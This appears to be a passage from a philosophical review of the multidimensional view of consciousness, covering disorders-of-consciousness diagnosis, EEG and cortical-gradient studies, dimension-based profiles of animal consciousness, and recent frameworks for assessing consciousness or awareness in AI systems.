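They suggest finding the groups with cluster analysis, which sorts patients by overall similarity. They take the idea from palaeontologists who had recently redrawn the dinosaur family tree using 457 anatomical characteristics. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because dinosaurs have a true line of descent that a classification can get right or wrong, whereas the patient groups depend on which measurements the researchers include. The closest thing to an independent check is whether the groups predict recovery. The current labels leave out useful information about recovery, since vegetative patients with a traumatic injury have better prospects than those whose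 brains were starved of oxygen.

Bayne and colleagues reject the popular proposal to put covertly conscious patients in a separate category called "cognitive motor dissociation". They think the basic categories should reflect what a patient experiences and can do, regardless of how doctors found out. Bodien and colleagues nevertheless used the term in the title of their 2024 paper. The term is useful in practice because staff who see it will know that a patient who seems unconscious may be listening, but a note beside the main diagnosis could do the same.

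The French neurologist Lionel Naccache wanted to change the labels in the opposite direction, by renaming the minimally conscious state the "cortically mediated state". He argued that meeting the criteria for this state shows that the cortex is contributing to a patient's behaviour, but not that the patient is conscious. He defines consciousness by the ability to report one's own states, so he finds it paradoxical to attribute consciousness to patients who cannot report anything.

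In *Response to 'Minimally conscious state or cortically mediated state?'* (2018), Bayne, Hohwy and Owen argue that certainty about the cortex's involvement does not justify the label "cortically mediated state". The criteria also show with certainty that the patient is alive, but nobody would call the condition the "Still Alive State". The cortex contributes to the behaviour of recovered patients and healthy people too, so the new label would not distinguish them from minimally conscious patients. The three add that families want to know whether the patient has experiences. They also reject defining consciousness as reportability, because that would settle by definition the open question of whether babies and animals have experiences they cannot report.

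Bayne and colleagues are right about the definition, but Naccache's worry about evidence remains. They concede that nobody knows which kinds of visual tracking indicate consciousness. If a patient is diagnosed as minimally conscious only because their eyes follow a mirror, the diagnosis may be wrong, and charting that patient on eight dimensions would not help.

### Attempts to measure the dimensions

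Naccache was also the senior researcher on an early attempt to apply the multidimensional approach. In *Multidimensional cognitive evaluation of patients with disorders of consciousness using EEG*, Sergent, Faugeras and colleagues (2017) combined eight tests in one 90-minute session. They tested 15 healthy volunteers and 17 patients, and could use the recordings of 13 patients, of whom four were vegetative, eight minimally conscious and one conscious.

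In each trial, one side of a pair of headphones played the person's own name, another name or a sound with no voice in it. A beep followed just over half a second later, on the same side or the other. Volunteers pressed a button on the side of the beep, while patients were asked to squeeze the hand on that side or imagine doing so. In some blocks the first sound did not predict the side of the beep, and in others the beep was on the same side as the first sound 75% of the time.

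Five of the tests looked for simple effects, such as recognising one's name or anticipating the beep. The other three looked for changes in brain activity between the two kinds of block, which require a person to pick up a pattern over many trials. Results for seven of the eight were:

| Effect | Healthy volunteers | Minimally conscious | Vegetative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating the beep | 15 of 15 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
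| Shifting attention to the side of the first sound | 8 of 15 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Detecting a mismatch of sides | 11 of 15 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Preparing a movement | 8 of 15 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Anticipating more when the first sound is a clue | 5 of 15 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Shifting attention more when it is a clue | 3 of 15 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Detecting that a mismatch is unusual | 8 of 15 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

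No single test separated the two groups of patients. But five patients, including the conscious one, showed one of the three high-level effects, and at most two would have been identified using any one of those tests alone. No vegetative patient showed a high-level effect. The minimally conscious patient with the most low-level effects recovered best and could communicate again a year later.

With so few patients, the study is only a proof of concept, as Sergent and colleagues call it. The tests can also miss a capacity that a person has. All 15 volunteers were pressing a button, but the test for preparing a movement detected this in only eight. On each patient's chart, the length of a spoke shows how statistically secure an effect is, not how much of a capacity the patient has, so a short spoke can mean a weak capacity or just a noisy recording.

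The study's success also provides little evidence about whether consciousness has several dimensions, because it came from counting a patient as showing high-level processing if any of three tests was positive. This is a good way to find consciousness, but it treats the tests as three chances to detect the same thing.

In 2021, Jasmine Walter asked which dimensions the existing one-number measures pick up. She compared results from conditions where researchers know more about people's experiences than they do with unresponsive patients. She found that high brain complexity goes with rich sensory experience and loosely constrained attention, as in the psychedelic state. This combination is not ideal for pursuing a goal or responding to the outside world, so a higher complexity score need not mean a better condition overall. If she is right, complexity measures mainly track one part of the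 space, and a patient who scores low might still have good control over rather sparse experience.

Huang, Mashour and Hudetz (2023), in *Functional geometry of the cortex encodes dimensions of consciousness*, looked for the dimensions in cortical gradients, which arrange brain areas along a continuum according to how similarly they are connected. *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness* describes the three main gradients. One runs from areas that handle a single sense to areas that combine information into abstract contents, another from vision to touch and movement, and another from areas that quieten during tasks to areas that become active. Huang and colleagues found that drugs, brain injury and psychiatric illness each degrade one or more of the gradients, depending on the condition. According to Michigan Medicine's *Geometry of the brain, dimensions of the mind*, the three gradients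 seemed to match arousability, awareness and sensory organisation.

Different conditions disturb different gradients, as the multidimensional view would predict. However, the method describes any brain by several gradients, whether or not experience has several dimensions, and the researchers are interpreting when they match gradients to dimensions. Arousability is also an odd dimension of consciousness, because vegetative patients can be awake and apparently experience nothing.

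### Choosing the dimensions and combining them

Each of these projects needs a way to tell a dimension of consciousness from something that only accompanies it. Heart rate, for example, differs between sleep and waking, but nobody would count it as a dimension of consciousness. McKilliam proposes that a capacity is consciousness-related only if it cannot be specified without mentioning consciousness. The ability to experience colour meets this condition, but breathing does not.

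The test correctly excludes breathing, but it also admits abilities it should exclude. The ability to report a conscious experience of colour passes, but so would the ability to walk towards a consciously seen cup, and losing that ability to a broken leg does not change anyone's global state. McKilliam could reply that what matters is whether the content reaches the systems that plan movement, which would exclude the leg. But we could then ask whether losing the ability to plan movement changes a person's global state.

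It is harder to say whether memory is a dimension of consciousness. McKilliam points out that waking up during surgery is especially distressing for patients who remember it afterwards, so researchers studying such cases care about memory. They are right to, but a patient who later forgets a pain still felt it at the time. McKilliam also argues that a treatment would be unsatisfactory if it restored all of a patient's experiences but not the ability to act on them. This shows that control matters to patients, but it doesn't show that control is part of consciousness. Gating is a stronger candidate for a dimension of phenomenal consciousness, because a change in which contents can enter consciousness changes what it can be like to be the person. The case for including functional dimensions is stronger if the chart is meant to describe a person's whole mental life.

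Doctors also have to make single decisions, such as who gets a place in rehabilitation, and a chart with eight spokes doesn't put patients in order. As with global states in general, the order of two patients can depend on how much weight each dimension gets. A reasonable solution is to choose the weights for a purpose. If several measurements together predict recovery, researchers can find the weights that predict it best and use them to make a scale of prognosis. Different weights might be best for deciding who needs pain relief. Neither scale would measure a level of consciousness, but both could be more useful than a scale that did.

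### Detecting consciousness without describing it

In 2019 Bayne, Seth and Massimini, all members of the CIFAR program, asked "Are There Islands of Awareness?" In slides published by the National Academies, the question is whether consciousness can occur in a brain, or part of one, that is fully isolated from the body and the outside world. One possible case is a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected to treat severe epilepsy but left in place with its blood supply. Another is an organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

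An island could not obey an instruction because it could not hear one, so the paper turns to measures of brain complexity, such as the perturbational complexity index. This seems awkward for Bayne, because the index was introduced to measure the level of consciousness, and he denies that there is such a thing.

CIFAR says Bayne's recent research concerns how to validate ways of detecting consciousness, and whether a "consciousness metre" is possible at all. This work is compatible with the multidimensional view, because detecting consciousness requires only a cut-off, not a ranking of the scores above it. The multidimensional view addresses a separate question, which is what a patient's consciousness is like.

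In practice the two are harder to separate, because every detector picks up something in particular and so works better in some parts of the space than in others. Imagery tasks detect people who can understand speech and control their thoughts. Complexity measures, if Walter is right, are best at detecting people with rich sensory experience. Both might miss a patient who feels only a dull, persistent pain and has no control over anything.

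Researchers also set the index's cut-off using people whose dimensions of consciousness presumably varied together in the usual ways, but a disconnected hemisphere might combine them in a way that no healthy person does. A high score from such a hemisphere would still be some evidence of consciousness, because the tissue is human and its response resembles that of a conscious brain. A low score would be much weaker evidence that consciousness is absent, unless researchers knew which kinds of experience the index tends to miss.

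## Comparing animal species and AI systems

In their 2016 paper, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen judge an organism's global state against what that organism can ordinarily do, much as McKilliam does in counting a baby as fully awake. They therefore see no reason to think that a healthy, alert animal is in a different global state from a healthy, alert human, even if its experiences are much simpler.

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, use dimensions to describe how the experience of one healthy species differs from another's. They reason that if conscious states vary in several ways among brain-injured humans, the normal states of different species should vary in at least as many. They write that asking whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense".

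Extending the dimensions to species is natural, but it changes what is being compared. The original dimensions describe how one creature's condition changes when it falls asleep, takes a drug or is injured, while the new ones describe lasting differences between creatures in their normal condition. Even if nobody can rank dreaming against sedation, humans might still rank above octopuses on every dimension, so the case for using dimensions to compare species needs its own evidence about animals.

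### Five dimensions of animal consciousness

Perceptual richness is the amount of detail an animal consciously perceives. Birch and colleagues refuse to give a species one overall score for it, because the senses differ. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual ones. Vision itself has three components:

- bandwidth, which is how much the animal sees at once;
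- acuity, which is how small a difference it can notice;
- categorisation power, which is how well it sorts what it sees into kinds.

A species that does better on all three has richer visual experience. If one species sees a wide scene coarsely and another sees a narrow one sharply, there may be no answer to which has the richer visual experience. The problem that led people to give up a single scale can therefore recur within a single dimension.

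Measuring perceptual richness is hard because animals, like people, perceive some things unconsciously. Trace conditioning may help distinguish conscious from unconscious perception. In this test, an animal hears a tone and, after a gap of perhaps a second, feels a puff of air in its eye. There is evidence that people learn to connect the tone with the puff only if they consciously experience both, and the order in which they come. If an animal learns the connection, that is some evidence that it consciously hears the tone.

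Evaluative richness concerns experiences that feel good or bad. An animal's experience is richer in this sense if the animal weighs many things at once and responds to small differences between them. In one experiment, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber, and they put up with lower temperatures for sweeter solutions. The rats were apparently weighing taste and temperature in a common currency. Experiments with iguanas and hermit crabs have given similar results. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that combining information from different senses may not strictly require consciousness. They also point out that nobody has compared how sophisticated these trade-offs are in different species, and ranking species on this dimension would require that comparison.

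Unity is the degree to which everything an animal experiences at one moment belongs to a single perspective. Birds have no structure like the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain in most mammals, so it is a serious question whether a bird contains two conscious subjects. Researchers can train a pigeon to respond to something it sees with one eye, then show the same thing to the other eye. The training carries over for the lower front part of the visual field, which guides pecking. In nearly all pigeons, it does not carry over for the upper front or the sides. This shows that some information stays on one side of the brain, but a single subject might also have poor access to some of what it has learned.

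Integration across time covers the smooth flow of experience from one moment to the next and the ability to recall past events or imagine future ones. For the longer timescale, Birch and colleagues cite experiments in which California scrub-jays planned ahead when deciding where to store food. For the shorter one, they propose a test based on an illusion. When two dots of different colours flash one after the other in different places, people see one dot that moves and changes colour on the way. Researchers could test whether an animal has the same illusion by training it to respond differently to moving and stationary dots.

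Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. It ranges from telling one's own movements apart from outside events, through awareness of one's body as a lasting object, to awareness of oneself as the subject of experiences. The usual test for body awareness is whether an animal that sees a mark in a mirror recognises that the mark is on its own body. Chimpanzees, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies have reportedly passed. In 2019 researchers reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, scraped its throat after seeing a coloured mark there in a mirror. Either this kind of awareness is more common than people thought, or the test is less demanding than they thought.

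Birch and colleagues draw profiles of elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods (such as octopuses and cuttlefish), but caution that the profiles are "conjectures based on current evidence". For example, they suggest that experience is most unified in mammals, less so in birds and least in cephalopods. They base this on anatomy and accept that behavioural evidence may overturn it.

### Profiles of corvids, primates and rodents

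In *Dimensions of Corvid Consciousness* (2025), Veit, Browning and colleagues used the framework to review what scientists know about corvids. They assume corvids are conscious and ask what their experience is like. There is plenty of evidence about their senses. Eurasian jays could match real moving objects to videos running at 120 frames a second, which suggests they saw smooth motion. Humans on average stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second. Corvids also use smell more than people once believed, since magpies recovered more hidden food when it smelled of cod liver oil.

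There is less evidence on evaluation in corvids. New Caledonian crows responded more optimistically to an ambiguous stimulus after using tools, and ravens responded more pessimistically after watching a companion in a bad mood. But Veit and colleagues regard trade-offs like the rats' as perhaps the strongest evidence of evaluative richness, and they found only one relevant study of corvids, an observation of wild birds approaching carcasses. A low score for corvids on this dimension would therefore mostly reflect a lack of experiments.

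The philosophers Leonard Dung and Albert Newen proposed larger changes to the framework in *Profiles of animal consciousness* (2023). They object that Birch and colleagues conflate whether a species is conscious with what its consciousness is like. An animal that learns to tell apart two very similar shades probably has rich colour vision if it is conscious, but the learning is poor evidence that it is conscious. Trace conditioning, by contrast, is good evidence of consciousness but reveals little about what the animal's experience is like.

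They therefore sort the tests into strong and weak indicators. Clear evidence of one strong indicator, such as a sense of owning one's body, counts as strong evidence that a species is conscious. A weak indicator, such as a simple form of learning, counts as weak evidence unless the animal has it to a high degree and also has many others. This caution is justified because rats can learn simple associations even after surgeons have cut the spinal cord, which stops the stimuli from reaching the brain.

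Dung and Newen also increase the number of dimensions to ten. They separate the unity of the experienced world from the unity of the experienced self, and add six dimensions: the intensity of good and bad feelings, the sense of controlling one's actions, the sense of owning one's body, reasoning, learning and abstraction. They score animals on each dimension from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Each animal gets twelve scores rather than ten because both kinds of unity are scored once for a single moment and once across time.

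| Dimension | Primates | Rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative richness | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative intensity | 0 | 0 |
| Unity of the world, at a time | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the world, across time | 3 | 2 |
| Unity of the self, at a time | 3 | 0 |
| Unity of the self, across time | 3 | 2 |
| Agency | 3 | 2 |
| Ownership | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 2 |
| Learning | 3 | 2 |
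| Abstraction | 3 | 3 |

Rodents don't score higher than primates on any dimension. Dung and Newen conclude that, if further research confirms this result, primates have a "higher level" of consciousness in a meaningful sense. So a framework with many dimensions can still rank two groups of animals, as it can rank waking above light sedation.

The ranking is fragile, though. A 0 can mean that nobody has found evidence either way, and primates and rodents both get 0 for intensity because nobody knows how to compare it between species. Yet how much a pain hurts may matter more for the treatment of animals than anything else in the table. The scores also combine evidence from different species, so a profile of "rodents" may not fit any actual rodent, as Dung and Newen warn. For example, the brown rat stops seeing flicker at 39 flashes a second and the golden-mantled ground squirrel at 120.

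The result also depends on how finely one divides the dimensions. Dung and Newen give one score for all the senses, which Birch and colleagues had advised against. They acknowledge that dogs would probably score higher than humans on smell if perceptual richness had a separate score for each sense. Humans would then no longer score at least as high as dogs on every dimension, and the ranking would disappear without any new discovery about either species.

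Researchers also disagree about which test belongs to which dimension. In reversal learning, an animal has to learn that a choice that used to bring a reward no longer does. Birch and colleagues list this as a test of perceptual richness, Veit and colleagues use it as evidence of evaluative richness, and Dung and Newen treat it as a test of learning. A crow that is good at it would get a different profile from each group. Choosing dimensions is therefore at least as serious a problem for animals as it is for patients.

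### Three questions about AI

The 2016 paper does not discuss AI. Someone who asks about consciousness in an AI system may want to know how likely the system is to be conscious, how conscious it is, or in what ways it is conscious. The first two questions are easy to confuse because both can be answered with a number between zero and one. A 10% probability that a system is conscious describes the evidence and does not mean that the system is a tenth as conscious as a person. If it is conscious, its experience might be very rich.

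Most recent work, including *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 18 others, addresses the probability that a system is conscious. Four of the paper's contributors, Tim Bayne, Stephen Fleming, Liad Mudrik and Megan Peters, are members of the CIFAR program. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* summarises the proposal as extracting computational indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories. For instance, if global workspace theory is right, it makes sense to look for a mechanism that shares information across the whole system. A system with more indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but not necessarily more conscious.

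The proposal assumes that performing the right computations could be enough for consciousness. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* contrasts this assumption with biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to living things. If biological naturalism is true, a computer could have every indicator on the list without experiencing anything. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone can yet judge a particular AI system to be conscious.

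The research organisation Rethink Priorities tries to account for such disagreement quantitatively. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) assess a system from 13 standpoints, which include scientific theories and less formal views about what makes something conscious. The model has 206 indicators, from being made of carbon compounds to solving visual puzzles. Experts estimate how likely the system is to have each one, except where the answer is obvious. These estimates change the probability that the system has broader features, such as attention or a model of itself, which in turn changes the probability of consciousness according to each standpoint. The researchers then average the 13 results, giving more weight to the standpoints that experts find more plausible.

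They started every system at a probability of one in six, to avoid building in an opinion about which ones are conscious. The final probability depends heavily on this starting point. In a made-up example, if the evidence is half as likely to turn up in a conscious system as in an unconscious one, a starting probability of one in six (odds of 1 to 5) falls to about 9% (odds of 1 to 10). Starting at one half, the same evidence gives 33%. In a shorter account, *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026) therefore say that they do not endorse the final probabilities and have more confidence in the comparisons.

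The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. It counted much more strongly against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, and strongly favoured consciousness in chickens and even more strongly in humans. There was some evidence for consciousness in the language models from standpoints that stress complex thought or human-like behaviour, but strong evidence against it from standpoints that stress biology or having a body. The models of 2024 are now far behind the best systems, so the result is a poor guide to current AI.

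Shiller and colleagues note that some of the model's indicators come in degrees, so an expert's estimate may partly reflect how much of a property a system has, as well as how likely the system is to have it. Two systems can therefore get different probabilities of consciousness because one has more of some ability, though the final number is still a probability rather than a degree of consciousness.

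### Testing humans first

"Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond", which Bayne and other CIFAR members published in 2024, also concerns whether a system is conscious. They propose validating a test first on ordinary adult humans, whose consciousness nobody seriously doubts, and then extending it step by step to less familiar cases. The tests they consider include following commands, responding to a story and the perturbational complexity index.

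Brown and colleagues replied that the paper seemed to put animals, especially invertebrates, too late in the order, after coma patients and even AI. Bayne, Seth and colleagues answered in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that this misreads a chart meant to show where each test can be applied. They had grouped animals closely related to humans with infants and unresponsive patients, and had described AI systems, lab-grown brain tissue and xenobots (tiny artificial organisms) as further from ordinary adults than any of these. They agree that researchers should study animals, but insist on starting with humans. For example, scientists link rapid eye movements in sleep with experience only because people have woken up and reported dreams.

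The strategy described in the reply is meant to test whether something is conscious, and it does not use the multidimensional view. Bayne and Owen, two of the people who proposed the dimensions, both signed the reply, so they did not rely on dimensions when comparing patients, animals and machines. Their approach is compatible with the multidimensional view, as is Bayne's research on a consciousness metre.

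Dimensions still matter for interpreting a failed test. Dung and Newen point out that a search for human signs of consciousness will miss an animal whose consciousness shows itself differently. They therefore want to add tests suited to each species, even when the link to human consciousness is less direct. This is reasonable for animals, which share an evolutionary history with humans, but riskier for AI, because developers train language models on human writing, and a model may imitate a sign of consciousness without having whatever produces it in people.

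### Profiles of artificial systems

In 2025 Evers, Farisco and colleagues, in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, took up the question of the ways in which an AI system might be conscious. They collect dimensions from earlier work, including all those that Birch and colleagues and Dung and Newen use for animals, and suggest some of their own. The others fall into three groups:

- contents: the richness of the senses, the representation of objects and the understanding of meaning;
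- functions: planning and self-control, forming memories, acting intentionally, reasoning, controlling attention, staying alert and being aware of one's own mental states;
- social capacities: anticipating what others will do, cooperating towards shared goals and sharing with those in need.

Few of these dimensions clearly concern experience. The intensity of good and bad feelings does, because a feeling has intensity only if someone feels it. Sensory richness does if it means how detailed conscious perception is, but not if it means how much detail a system records, since a camera records detail too. A machine might reason, remember and cooperate without feeling anything. Evers and colleagues leave open whether the dimensions they collect belong to consciousness or only to cognition. They also compare a human with an AI system in an illustrative chart that uses speculative values.

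Evers and colleagues try out their approach on awareness, which they define as selecting relevant information and using it intentionally to reach a goal. One of their examples is a robot that switches between following learned habits and working out the long-term effects of its actions, to save computing. They deny that the robot acts intentionally, but think it may have one important dimension of awareness because it selects information that serves its goals. They also claim that a system which acts intentionally and attaches value to information has subjective experience. That claim needs more support, since many learning programs assign values to outcomes, and few people would conclude from this alone that the programs feel anything.

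Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, avoid the problem by setting consciousness aside. They use "awareness" for the ability to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, and make no claim about experience. Their five provisional dimensions are all abilities:

| Dimension | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Spatial awareness | Detect and use distances, directions and positions, as in mapping a room |
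| Temporal awareness | Detect and use order, duration and change, as in anticipating an event |
| Self-awareness | Monitor its own physical state, as in noticing damage |
| Metacognitive awareness | Monitor and adjust its own processing, as in judging how confident to be |
| Agentive awareness | Recognise and adjust its possible actions in light of its surroundings and other agents |

A system has one of these abilities only if it succeeds reliably in varied conditions, so a thermostat does not qualify. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment with a swarm of warehouse robots. The robots were given either the exact position of a box or only the quarter of the area it was in, and they could either only detect a fault or also diagnose it. They were not most efficient when they had the most information of both kinds. Engineers can use a result like this without knowing whether the robots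 have experiences.

Self-awareness here requires much less than selfhood does for animals. A robot that detects a broken wheel would score above zero. A chart could show its score beside a chimpanzee's, but the two scores would measure the same thing only if both measured ability.

Near the end of their paper, Evers and colleagues claim that an AI system has some consciousness if it scores above zero on any dimension. This would be true if every dimension were a dimension of experience, but they leave that open. If an unconscious machine could have a given ability, that ability fails Lee's threshold condition, so a score above zero on it does not show that a machine is conscious.

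A profile describes how a system is conscious only if the system is conscious at all. Veit and colleagues can assume that crows are conscious because there is growing agreement that all birds are. There is no such agreement about AI, and charting a robot's abilities on more dimensions would not produce it.
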